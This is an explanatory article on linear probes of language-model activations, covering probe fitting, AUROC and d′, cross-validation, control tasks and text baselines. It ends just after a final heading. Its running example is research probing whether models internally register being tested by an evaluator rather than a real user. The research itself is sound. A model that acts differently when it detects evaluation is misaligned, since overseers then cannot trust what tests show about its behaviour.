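# Linear probes in base and instruction-tuned language models, and what a weak or missing signal shows

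## How a linear probe is trained and scored

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to test whether they carry information about some property of the input. The property might be whether a statement is true, whether a sentence is grammatical, or whether the person typing is an ordinary user or somebody testing the model. Training the probe does not change the network. If the probe labels new inputs correctly, the activations hold the information in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. A probe that does little or no better than guessing is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the feature, the model may encode it in a form that a weighted sum misses, or the experiment may have been too weak to tell.

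### Tokens, layers and the two kinds of model

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and each of several dozen layers adds its result to that vector. This running sum is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. In Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized open model from Alibaba, an activation has 4,096 entries.

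A mechanism called attention passes information between tokens, and the state at each position can draw on all earlier positions but no later ones (Laubrock, 2026, *Represented but misread*). Only the last token's activation can therefore reflect the whole prompt, and the model also produces its next word from that position. Many probing experiments read the activation there.

Developers first train a base model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. A base model continues documents, so it may well follow a question with more questions. All later training is called post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to answer as in sample conversations. Direct preference optimization (DPO) often follows, using pairs of better and worse answers to the same prompt to shift the model toward the better ones. Some developers add reinforcement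 learning. The result is an instruction-tuned model, which answers as an assistant. For a few open models, including OLMo 2 7B, developers have published the saved weights, or checkpoint, from every stage, so anyone can run the same probe on each.

### Where probes came from

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a separate linear classifier, or probe, to each layer of image-recognition networks. In the network ResNet-50, the probes' error on new images fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 near the output. A layer can't contain more information about an image than the pixels do, so the error fell because later layers made existing information easier for a linear classifier to use.

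Language researchers soon used linear probes to study grammar. In 2019, Hewitt and Manning showed that a linear probe could recover distances in a sentence's parse tree. They kept the probe linear because a more flexible one might have learned to parse by itself, according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026). In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026), probes for one grammatical phenomenon often also worked on others.

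### The procedure, on one example

To study whether a model registers that it is being tested, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, began with 16 pairs of short prompts. One prompt in each pair contains the words "You are talking to a real user:" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". Both prompts have the same task and match in length and style, so a probe cannot separate the classes by subject matter. Pairing also keeps the classes equal in size, which Bau Lab's *Tutorial*, a teaching text on interpretability, recommends for all probes. If 90 out of 100 prompts mentioned an evaluator, a probe that always answered "evaluator" would be right 90% of the time.

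Next, the experimenter runs the model on every prompt and saves the activation at one position and one layer. Heidari and colleagues used the last token and repeated the process at each layer, since a feature may be readable at one layer and not at another. This gave them 32 vectors per layer. The experimenter then fits a probe to the vectors and their labels, and tests it on prompts not used for fitting. For the test, Heidari and colleagues used 100 real conversations from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT logs, and 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark for honesty. At the best layer, the probe separated the two groups well above chance in all six models studied, while random directions in the same activations stayed near chance.

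### Two ways to fit the probe

Both common methods produce a direction *w*, a vector with as many entries as the activation, and score a prompt by the weighted sum *w·x*, where *x* is the prompt's activation. They differ in how they compute *w*.

Logistic regression turns the score into a probability, p = σ(w·x + b), where b is a constant and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With label y = 1 for "evaluator" and y = 0 for "real user", the fit minimizes

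L(w, b) = −(1/n) Σᵢ [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ] + α‖w‖²

over the n training prompts. The first part punishes confident wrong answers. The second is the L2 penalty, which holds the weights down. Without it the problem has no solution when a perfect separation exists, because larger weights always push the probabilities a little closer to 0 and 1. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses this loss on the last-token activations of base models and picks α on a separate development set. Laubrock also standardizes each coordinate beforehand. The penalty treats all weights alike, so a coordinate with a large numerical range would otherwise get off cheaply.

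The difference-of-means direction needs no optimization at all:

w = μ(evaluator) − μ(real user)

where μ is the average activation of a class. With paired prompts this equals the average difference within pairs. It is the formula that Heidari and colleagues used, except that they subtracted in the other order, so that in their paper a high score marks a real user. If the experimenter wants a yes or no, the usual threshold is the midpoint between the two projected class means.

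An example with two coordinates and invented numbers shows how the methods can differ. In it, an evaluator raises the first coordinate by 2, and a long task raises both coordinates together.

| Prompt (invented) | Activation | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long task, AI evaluator | (3, 2) | 3 | 1 |
| Long task, real user | (1, 2) | 1 | −1 |
| Short task, AI evaluator | (−1, −2) | −1 | 1 |
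| Short task, real user | (−3, −2) | −3 | −1 |

The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the difference of means is (2, 0) and only the first coordinate counts. This is the true effect of the evaluator, but the score makes a mistake: the short evaluator prompt gets −1 and the long user prompt gets 1. Logistic regression with a weak penalty settles close to the direction (1, −1). Subtracting the second coordinate cancels the effect of task length, and the classes come apart perfectly. (With a very strong penalty the weights stay near zero, where the loss falls fastest along the difference of means, and the two methods then agree.)

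For four new prompts, task length has no effect and something else changes only the second coordinate. The evaluator prompts are at (1, 2) and (1, −2), and the user prompts are at (−1, 2) and (−1, −2). The direction (1, 0) separates the two groups perfectly. The tilted direction (1, −1), which helped on the first set, gives the evaluator prompts scores of −1 and 3 and the user prompts scores of −3 and 1, so one user prompt scores higher than one evaluator prompt.

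Marks and Tegmark (2023) raised this objection to logistic regression in *The Geometry of Truth*. They proposed using the difference of means, w, for new kinds of data and a corrected version, Σ⁻¹w, for data like the training set. Here Σ is the covariance of the activations within the classes. If the activations in each class are normally distributed with equal covariance, the corrected direction is the same one that logistic regression finds.

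Experiments mostly support this division of labour, though the gaps in accuracy are often small. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), logistic regression was among the most accurate of four probe types at telling true statements from false, and the difference of means did reasonably well. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compares the two on the same held-out medical facts and finds little difference, except in one register of writing, where the difference of means was better in all four models. The two methods differ much more when researchers add the direction to the activations and observe the output. Marks and Tegmark did this in LLaMA-2-13B with directions fitted to statements about cities. The difference-of-means direction moved the model's verdicts on false Spanish translations 77% of the way to its verdicts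 on true ones, compared with 13% for the logistic direction.

Logistic regression suits cases with many training examples and test data that resemble them. The difference of means suits small training sets (16 pairs, for example), tests on unfamiliar data, and interventions. Neither method works if the class means are identical. Marks and Tegmark cite a theorem showing that the best linear predictor is then a constant.

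### AUROC and d′

Accuracy depends on where the threshold is set. If every score in a new dataset shifts upward by the same amount, the probe may label everything "evaluator" even though it still ranks the prompts perfectly. Many papers therefore report the AUROC, which is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. The prompts in the table above form four pairs of one evaluator prompt and one user prompt. The direction (1, 0) gets three of them right, for an AUROC of 0.75, and (1, −1) gets all four, for an AUROC of 1. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value well below that means the probe separates the classes but with the wrong sign. Heidari and colleagues found this in one model, Nemotron3-49B, where the AUROC fell to about 0.3 in the middle layers when they averaged the score over all tokens.

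Psychologists prefer the sensitivity measure d′ ("d-prime"), which Laubrock uses for probes and for the models' own answers alike. Imagine that the scores of both classes follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and that the centres lie d′ apart. The difference between a random positive score and a random negative one then has mean d′ and standard deviation √2, which leads to

d′ = √2 · z(AUROC)

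where z converts a probability into the matching point on the standard bell curve.

| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d′ | 0 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.81 | 3.29 |

Increasing the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.99 raises d′ far more than increasing it from 0.60 to 0.70. The formula gives infinity for a perfect AUROC, so Laubrock caps the AUROC just below 1, at a value that depends on the number of examples. The highest possible d′ is 3.64 with 100 pairs of statements and 4.54 with 748. Two perfect probes can therefore have different d′ values because one had more test data.

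### Why only held-out scores count

A probe on activations with d entries has d + 1 free parameters, one weight per entry plus the constant b. Suppose w·x + b must equal exactly +1 for every evaluator prompt and −1 for every user prompt. With n prompts, this gives n linear equations in d + 1 unknowns. If n is at most d + 1 and the activations are in general position (here, none lies in the flat space through the others), a solution exists for any labels, including labels assigned by coin toss.

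Laubrock tested whether probes can tell true statements from false ones in sets of 748 pairs, such as "The city of Bokaro is in India." and its false counterpart. In a model with 4,096-dimensional activations, a linear probe has 4,097 free parameters to fit these 1,496 statements, so it could reach perfect accuracy on its training statements even if the activations did not encode truth. Laubrock therefore scored the probes only on statements outside the training folds.

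Beyond d + 1 points the guarantee lapses, but only gradually. By a theorem of Thomas Cover from 1965, a linear classifier with a constant can realize

2 · Σₖ₌₀ᵈ C(n − 1, k)

of the 2ⁿ possible labellings of n points in general position, where C(n − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n − 1. For four points in a plane that is 14 of 16; in the invented table, the two failures are the labellings that put diagonally opposite corners of the parallelogram in one class. The textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) draws the practical consequence that random labels remain separable, on average, up to about twice as many points as dimensions. At 4,096 dimensions that is more than 8,000 prompts. Real activations have more structure than random points, and *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes that fewer labellings are separable when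 general position fails.

Still, actual models behave much as the count suggests. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, probed Qwen3-8B with 48 prompts, half of them on subjects politically sensitive in China. After Frank shuffled the labels at random, the probe still reached 100% accuracy on its training prompts at every layer from the third onward. In cross-validation, the experimenter divides the examples into parts called folds, trains the probe on all but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats until every fold has been left out once. Under this procedure, accuracy was about 50% with the shuffled labels, and between 73% and 100% across eight models with the real labels.

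Choosing the layer is also a form of fitting. A researcher who tries forty layers and reports the one with the best test score has used the test data to make that choice. For the model GLM-4, Frank reports 94.8% at the best layer and an average of 78.8% over a band of middle and late layers fixed in advance, though some of that gap may be a real effect of depth. Laubrock avoids the problem by comparing models at a fixed two thirds of their depth. Even on held-out prompts, a probe can score well from vocabulary alone, so careful studies add control tasks and text-only baselines.

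### Keeping relatives together

Held-out examples must also be independent of the training examples, and random splitting often fails to ensure this. Suppose an experimenter rewords one evaluator prompt about a tax return in five ways. If four versions land in the training folds and the fifth in the test fold, a probe that has learned only to associate tax returns with evaluators will classify the fifth correctly, which inflates the score.

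Splitting matched pairs between the training and test sets can instead lower the score. If the "real user" version of the tax prompt is in the training set and the "AI evaluator" version is in the test set, the same memorizing probe links tax returns with real users and misclassifies the evaluator version. When the true signal is weak, this can lower the AUROC to 0.5 or below, and an experimenter could mistake the flawed split for an absent feature.

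Grouped cross-validation solves this problem by putting everything that derives from one source into the same fold. Laubrock's chat corpus has 300 short messages from only 61 sources. Each source is a student's message together with its AI-written counterparts, and the folds hold out whole sources. The true and false versions of a statement also stay in the same fold. Laubrock resamples whole sources for the confidence intervals as well, since 300 related messages provide less evidence than 300 unrelated ones. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a stricter split that leaves entire types of scenario out of training, so that a probe cannot score well by relying on a familiar setting.

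## What it means to say that a model represents something

When a probe separates evaluator prompts from user prompts on held-out data, the result itself is narrow: at one position and one layer, a weighted sum tells the two kinds of prompt apart. Papers often describe this by saying that the model "represents" being tested, and they may describe a failed probe by saying that it does not. The word can stand for any of four claims:

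- The activations carry information about the feature. Someone who knew the activation, and had unlimited computing power, could guess the label better than someone who did not.
- The feature is linearly decodable. A linear probe guesses better than chance on new examples.
- The model represents the feature. Something in the activations stands in for it, and later layers respond to that stand-in.
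- The model uses the feature for a particular output. If the activations had indicated something else, that output would have changed accordingly.

Each of these can hold without the next. Suppose a prompt contains an encrypted message and the public key. Together they determine the plaintext, so the activations can carry full information about it, but no linear probe will recover it.

A probe can decode a feature that the model does not represent. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) illustrates this with a map of Toronto. The map carries information about the type of ink available at the factory that printed it, but a driver does not use that information, so the map represents streets and not ink. Similarly, a model would not represent a feature carried only by an entry of the residual stream that no later layer reads, even if a probe could decode the feature perfectly.

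A model can also represent a feature without using it to produce a particular output. For example, it might use the distinction between testers and users when somebody asks who is typing, but not when adding two numbers.

Usage varies between papers. Lee and colleagues call a feature "linearly represented" when a linear probe's expected loss stays within a stated tolerance. This meets only the decodability sense in the list above. They treat the model's use of the feature as a separate claim, and they limit both claims to one model, one location in it, one feature and one dataset.

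### Why the information is seldom missing

A model computes its activations from the text, so they cannot hold more information about a feature than the text does. In symbols,

I(h; Z) ≤ I(s; Z)

where s is the text, h the activation, Z the label, and I the mutual information, which is the average amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) applied this reasoning to probes in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. As Harding (2023) relates in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, they regard activations as close to lossless encodings of the input. If h determines the text completely, the inequality also holds in the other direction and the two amounts are equal. A powerful enough probe will then find as much about grammar in the activations as there is in the sentence, and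 its success reveals little about the model.

It is not obvious that activations do determine the text. A transformer normalizes vectors, adds them up and averages over tokens, and each of these steps can turn different inputs into the same output. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that the model as a whole almost always keeps different prompts apart. "Injective" means that no two prompts share an activation. Their theorem has these conditions:

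- The model is a decoder-only transformer, the GPT-style design in which attention looks only backward, with at least one attention head per block.
- The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite.
- All components are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that the common activation function GELU has.
- The starting weights come from a random distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian.
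- Training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1, on the full data or on batches.

Then, with probability one, any two different prompts have different final-layer activations at the last token.

The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their activations as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing one setting of the weights that gives the prompts different activations. Random starting weights therefore give the prompts different activations with probability one. A gradient step cannot turn a region of weight space with volume into a set without volume, so this remains true after training.

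A developer can still deliberately cause a collision by giving two tokens exactly the same embedding (the vector with which a token enters the network), because swapping those tokens then changes nothing. The theorem also leaves out Adam, the variant of gradient descent that developers generally use for large models, and it treats weights as exact real numbers, so experiments on released models matter too. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no collision in any model they tested, including the instruction-tuned Phi-4-mini-instruct. Rounding the weights to four bits produced none either. They also developed an algorithm that recovers the prompt by trying candidate tokens one position at a time until the computed activation matches the observed one. It reconstructed 20-token prompts from GPT-2 Small without error,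 but it needs the activations at every position. Recovering a prompt from the last activation alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise treats the difficulty as computational, since the theorem already guarantees that there is only one answer.

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that probes do not fail because information is missing. That seems right for features that the text settles. But information can be missing if a tester pastes in a real user's message word for word, because the text then contains nothing about who sent it. It can also be missing if the probe reads a token that comes before the cue. Otherwise, "the feature is absent" has to mean something other than "the information is absent", because a model that had learned nothing about tests would still carry the words "AI evaluator"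 forward in some form. That form may be very faint, since the two closest activations in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B were only 0.001 apart.

### Information that a given probe can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace Shannon's measure with one that depends on who is reading. Let V be a family of predictors, for example all logistic probes. Each predictor f assigns a probability f[x](y) to every label y after seeing x, and the family must also contain predictors that ignore x. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest expected loss within the family:

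H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[ −log₂ f[x](y) ]

H_V(Y) is the same quantity for predictors that see nothing. The usable information is the difference,

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

and with base-2 logarithms it comes in bits. If V contains every possible function, it equals Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only logistic probes, H_V(Y | X) is the loss from logistic regression without the penalty, so an experimenter can estimate it from the probe's loss on held-out prompts.

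Suppose prompts open with one of four sentences, which mention either an "AI evaluator" or a "real user" and either contain "not" or don't. Suppose also that the activation at some layer has two entries. The first is 1 for "AI evaluator" and −1 for "real user". The second is 1 for a sentence without "not" and −1 for a sentence with it.

| Opening (invented) | Activation (invented) | Is it a test? |
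|---|---|---|
| You are talking to an AI evaluator | (1, 1) | yes |
| You are not talking to a real user | (−1, −1) | yes |
| You are talking to a real user | (−1, 1) | no |
| You are not talking to an AI evaluator | (1, −1) | no |

Tests and non-tests are equally common, so H_V(Y) is 1 bit. Let "not" occur in a tenth of the prompts of each class. The noun then points to the right label 90% of the time, and the best logistic probe ignores the second entry and gives a probability of 0.9 to whatever the noun suggests. Its expected loss is

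−0.9 · log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 · log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47

which leaves about 0.53 bits of usable information. The result changes with the share of "not", although the model and its activations stay the same:

| Share of prompts with "not" | Usable by a linear probe | Usable by a probe that can also multiply the entries |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 10% | 0.53 bits | 1 bit |
| 25% | 0.19 bits | 1 bit |
| 50% | 0 bits | 1 bit |

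The product of the two entries is 1 for every test and −1 for everything else, so a probe that can multiply always succeeds. The linear column shows why Lee and colleagues insist on naming the dataset. A linear probe would detect a strong feature on prompts that rarely contain "not" and none on a balanced set.

Computation can increase usable information, but it cannot increase Shannon information. Xu and colleagues give the example of decryption, which adds no Shannon information to a message but makes its contents available to a reader. Similarly, if a later layer multiplies the two entries and writes the product into a third, a linear probe at that layer can recover the full bit. The fall in probe error that Alain and Bengio found in image networks is also a gain in usable information.

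The same formula can measure what a layer adds to something simpler. *Conditional probing*, a 2021 paper on usable information beyond a baseline, gives one probe only a baseline B, such as the word vectors at the model's input, and gives another both B and the activation φ(X). The difference in their losses estimates

H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, φ(X))

For the evaluator prompts, this would be the part of the signal that a probe of the same kind could not get from the input words alone.

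The choice of family remains open. Probes are interesting mainly as substitutes for the rest of the model, and the rest of the model is not linear. Yetman compares the situation to a scavenger hunt. If a child can follow the clues, an adult surely can, but if the child gets stuck, the adult may still succeed. A linear probe's success is therefore good evidence that later layers could read the feature, and its failure is much weaker evidence that they could not. (Repeated failure with varied probes carries more weight.)

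### When a feature is linearly absent

For linear probes there is an exact condition for having nothing to find. It is the theorem that Marks and Tegmark cite, and it comes from work on concept erasure, which aims to remove a feature from a model's activations. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that the following two statements are equivalent, provided that every class occurs and the activations have a finite mean:

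- For every convex loss, no linear predictor Wx + b has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor.
- All classes have the same mean activation.

A loss is convex if the loss at the average of several predictions is never more than the average of their losses. The logistic loss and the squared error are both convex.

A linear predictor can't beat a constant one when all classes have the same mean. Because the loss is convex, the predictor's average loss within each class is at least the loss at its average prediction for that class. Because the predictor is linear, that average prediction equals its prediction at the class mean. If the means are equal, this is the same value for every class, so a constant predictor with that value does at least as well.

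The converse is easy to check for two equally common classes and the logistic loss. A probe with w = 0 and b = 0 always assigns each class a probability of 50%. At that point, the gradient of the loss with respect to w is −¼(μ₁ − μ₀), where μ₁ and μ₀ are the class means. If the means differ, moving w a small step along μ₁ − μ₀ lowers the loss.

In the invented example with "not" in half the prompts, the tests lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the others at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both groups have mean (0, 0), so the difference-of-means direction is the zero vector and logistic regression returns a constant. This pattern is called XOR (exclusive or), and it is one of the two labellings of these four points that no line can separate.

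Lee and colleagues describe a similar real case in a model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for black against white discs reached 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my disc" against "your disc" reached 99%. To get a disc's colour from its owner, you also need to know whose turn it is, just as you need to know whether "not" is present to get the label from the noun in the earlier example.

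The theorem is about expected convex loss, but papers often report other scores, such as accuracy, which is not convex. In the XOR example, a classifier that adds the two entries and answers "test" only when the sum exceeds 1 gets three of the four openings right, so accuracy can reach 75% even when the means are equal. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a linear score can also have an informative AUROC when the means agree. For instance, if every negative example scores 0 and the positives score 1, 1, 1 and −3, both means are 0 and the AUROC is 0.75. A logistic probe fitted to its optimum would miss this because it outputs a constant, which gives an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the fitting data.

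Two groups can also have the same overall mean but differ clearly within subgroups. Among the openings without "not", the noun alone separates tests from non-tests perfectly. He and colleagues found a comparable effect in embeddings (summary vectors) of hospital chest X-rays, where chest tubes are strongly associated with a diagnosis of collapsed lung. After they changed the embeddings so that images with and without a tube had the same mean, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

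### Harding's criteria

To test whether a model represents a decodable feature, Harding bases experiments on three criteria that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept. The activations must bear information about the feature, the model must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for an activation to misrepresent the feature. Harding presents these criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition.

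Activations meet the information criterion for a feature if some probe predicts that feature with low enough loss on held-out data. With a sufficiently flexible probe, nearly any feature that the text determines will qualify, including the XOR feature at a layer where the model has not yet combined the noun with "not". Whether a model represents a feature therefore depends mostly on the other two criteria. Claims about single prompts face a further problem, because mutual information describes how two quantities vary together, so a single activation has none. Harding concludes that one can speak of the information in a single activation only relative to a way of decoding it, which in practice is a probe.

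To test whether a model uses a feature, an experimenter alters the activation so that every plausible probe for that feature becomes less certain, while probes for other features give nearly the same answers. If the model's output then gets worse in the expected way, the model was using the information. For example, suppose a model choosing the verb after "the man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing information about singular and plural changes this to 50% each, that is evidence that the model used it. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, the intervention has damaged something else.

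XOR produces the opposite mistake, in which an experimenter who relies on linear erasure wrongly concludes that the model did not use the feature. LEACE, the erasure method of Belrose and colleagues, removes whatever part of the activations covaries with the label. Nothing does in the balanced example, so LEACE leaves the activations unchanged and the output cannot change. Yet a later layer might multiply the two entries and base its answer on the product. Harding raises the general problem with an older linear method, which covers only linear ways of reading the information, although later layers may have others.

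The concept of misrepresentation is meant to explain a model's errors. In Harding's example, a model wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher tests this by shifting the activation toward "noun" without changing other features. If the model then rates the sentence as more acceptable, it had misrepresented the word.

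The same test could distinguish a probe's errors from the model's. Suppose an ordinary user types an exam-style question and the probe classifies it as a test. If shifting the activation toward "real user" improves the answer as expected, the model had misrepresented the user as a tester. If nothing changes, the error may be only in the probe. Harding also distinguishes misrepresenting a feature from not representing it at all, which matters when interpreting weak results. A probe that reads the model's representation accurately will mislabel inputs that the model misrepresents, so those errors do not show that the feature is absent.

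Yetman would drop the misrepresentation criterion because a representation can be accurate when behaviour fails and inaccurate when it succeeds. A driver who holds an accurate map upside down reliably gets lost, while a driver who stays on the highways does well with a map on which only the highways are correct. This objection seems stronger against Harding's test than against the criterion. The highway driver's map does misrepresent the side streets, so misrepresentation is possible, and Harding grants that it does not always harm performance. But correcting those streets would not improve the driver's route, so a test based on improved performance would miss the error.

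Yetman also objects that Harding's criteria apply to one task at a time. Yetman thinks a representation should help explain behaviour across many tasks, as a map of Toronto helps explain trips between any two points in the city. The two accounts therefore differ on when a model can represent a feature without using it. For Harding, representing a feature for a task includes using it for that task, so a model can represent the feature without using it only when the output in question belongs to another task. Yetman requires the representation to play a role in behaviour related to the feature more generally, so a model could represent testing and still not use that representation in a given reply.

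A harder case for misrepresentation is a model that treats "You are not talking to an AI evaluator" as a test. The model may represent testing and be mistaken about this prompt. Or it may correctly represent that the prompt mentions an evaluator and have no representation of testing. Both descriptions lead to the same predictions on prompts without "not". Harding accepts that when two features are correlated in the training data and no intervention can change one without the other, there may be no fact about which of them the activations represent. Here, prompts with "not" separate the two features, so an experimenter who includes them can at least test which one the model represents.

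## Why a high probe score can overstate what the model has learned

The words "AI evaluator" and "real user" are enough to separate the 32 prompts on which Heidari and colleagues trained their probe. A probe could therefore classify all of them correctly on almost any network whose activations preserve those words, whether or not the network has learned anything about tests. Interpreting a score requires a baseline: how well a similar classifier does without the model's learning. The same is true of low scores. An AUROC of 0.6 is a weak signal if the words alone give 0.5, but it shows nothing that the model added if the words alone also give 0.6.

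### Control tasks

A probe can reach a high score partly by memorizing. To measure how much, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied part-of-speech tagging, where the probe reads the activation for one word and chooses among 45 tags, such as "singular noun". For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and gave every occurrence of the word that same tag. If "run" draws "adjective", it counts as an adjective in every sentence. A probe can only get this right by recognizing the word and remembering its arbitrary tag. They then defined

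selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The model was ELMo, a language model from 2018 with two recurrent layers on top of its word embeddings.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ELMo's first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network with 1,000 hidden units, first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same with 10 hidden units, first layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
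| Linear, ELMo's second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Linear, untrained network on ELMo's embeddings | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The network with 1,000 hidden units gained a tenth of a point on the real tags and could memorize most of the random ones. In the last two rows, a probe on ELMo's second layer is barely more accurate than one on an untrained network, but the layer may still have learned something about parts of speech. Words are harder to recognize from the second layer, so a probe that does about as well there probably relies on something other than word identity.

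In those rows, the same kind of probe gets different control scores on different activations. This is a weakness of control tasks, because the score does not measure the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions them for this reason, but they are still used, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025).

For whole prompts, an experimenter could toss a coin to label each underlying task, such as a tax return, and give every rewording of that task the same label. Grouped cross-validation keeps all rewordings of a task in the same fold, so memorizing these labels does not help on held-out tasks, and the control score should be near chance.

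### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, count how many bits it takes to communicate the labels to someone who already has the activations. Suppose Alice has both and Bob has only the activations. They start with identical untrained probes. Alice sends the first few labels at full cost, and both train their probes on them. She then encodes the next block using the probe's predictions, which costs −log₂ p bits for a label to which the probe gave probability p. Both retrain on everything sent so far, and so on until Bob has all the labels. The total is

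L = t₁ · log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1)

where K is the number of classes, t₁ the size of the first block and pᵢ the probe after i blocks. To take invented numbers, suppose there are 100 labels of two kinds, and a probe guesses until it has learned the task and then gives each correct label a probability of 0.95. If it needs 10 examples to learn, the code takes about 17 bits. If it needs 50, it takes about 54 bits, although the final accuracy is the same.

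On ELMo's input embeddings, accuracy was higher for meaningless random tags (96.3%) than for real ones (93.7%). Code length, for which lower is better, was 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. Across ten probe settings, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight and code length in none.

Another version of the method directly adds the length of a description of the probe's weights. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses the online version above instead because earlier work found it gives tighter estimates, though Voita and Titov got similar results from both.

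Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, doubt that code length is needed for simple probes with plenty of data. In that case, the code length of the weights is roughly (p/2) · log n, where p is the number of weights and n is the number of examples. This length is the same whichever network supplied the activations. The approximation assumes that n is much larger than p. Voita and Titov's tagging probe had about two million weights and 950,000 training words, so the objection applies better to linear probes than to their probe.

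### What the text alone gives away

*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) compares several baselines on one task, recognizing which of ten emotions a written description expresses:

| Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chance | 10.0% |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Probe on input embeddings | 54.5% |
| Word frequencies, no model | 54.6% |
| Probe on layer 11 | 63.6% |

The probe is 54 points above chance but only 9 above the word frequencies.

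Training a probe on **shuffled labels** shows what score the procedure yields when there is nothing to learn. The test is most useful when the experimenter repeats every step, including the choice of the best layer. Suppose the best of forty layers reaches an AUROC of 0.58 on shuffled labels. Then 0.58 on the real labels means little. A probe that scores higher on the real labels may still rely on vocabulary, length or anything else that correlates with them. The test can also miss leakage between related prompts, because shuffling labels one by one breaks the match between a prompt's label and those of its rewordings.

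**Word-frequency classifiers** can show how much of a probe's score vocabulary alone might explain. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) turns each prompt into a list with one number per word, giving less weight to words that occur in most prompts (TF-IDF), and fits a logistic regression to these lists. It also tries word pairs, short character sequences and prompt length, and uses the best text classifier's score as the floor. For probes that detect AI-written text, Laubrock adds surface statistics such as sentence length.

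Some researchers include a baseline in their criteria for judging probes. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats both always guessing the most common label and the best text classifier. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) requires one of its probes to beat a word-frequency baseline by 10 percentage points.

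The margin between probes and word-frequency classifiers varies a lot between features. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), word frequencies came within 0.01 to 0.03 AUROC of the probes for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in Gemma-3-12B, and within 0.03 to 0.08 in Llama-3.1-8B. For sentiment, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.97 from activations and 0.83 from word frequencies, which do not capture that "not bad" is praise. A fair comparison also requires enough data for the text classifier, whose AUROC for toxic language in the same paper was 0.84 with 500 labels and 0.90 with about 5,000.

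A model may have the feature even when the probe only ties with the text classifier. If the words alone determine the label, a model that understood the text perfectly would also produce a tie, so the experimenter needs other prompts to distinguish understanding from word recognition. A word-frequency classifier trained on Heidari and colleagues' matched pairs would rely almost entirely on the words that differ, such as "evaluator" and "real", and would be of little use on the real conversations and benchmark prompts in their test. Their probe must have picked up something more, though the two test collections also differ in format.

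For a probe on **input embeddings**, experimenters usually average the vectors over the whole text, since the last token may be identical in every prompt. Embeddings place words with similar meanings near each other, so this baseline can recognize "grader" after training on "evaluator". A probe on a later layer that beats it is using information that depends on how the words combine. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel and colleagues estimated how much the language model BERT adds to word vectors that ignore context. For part-of-speech tagging, they found a gain in only five of eleven languages, because most words allow few parts of speech and context has little to add. For grammatical relations, the gain was at most 12%.

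### The same architecture with random weights

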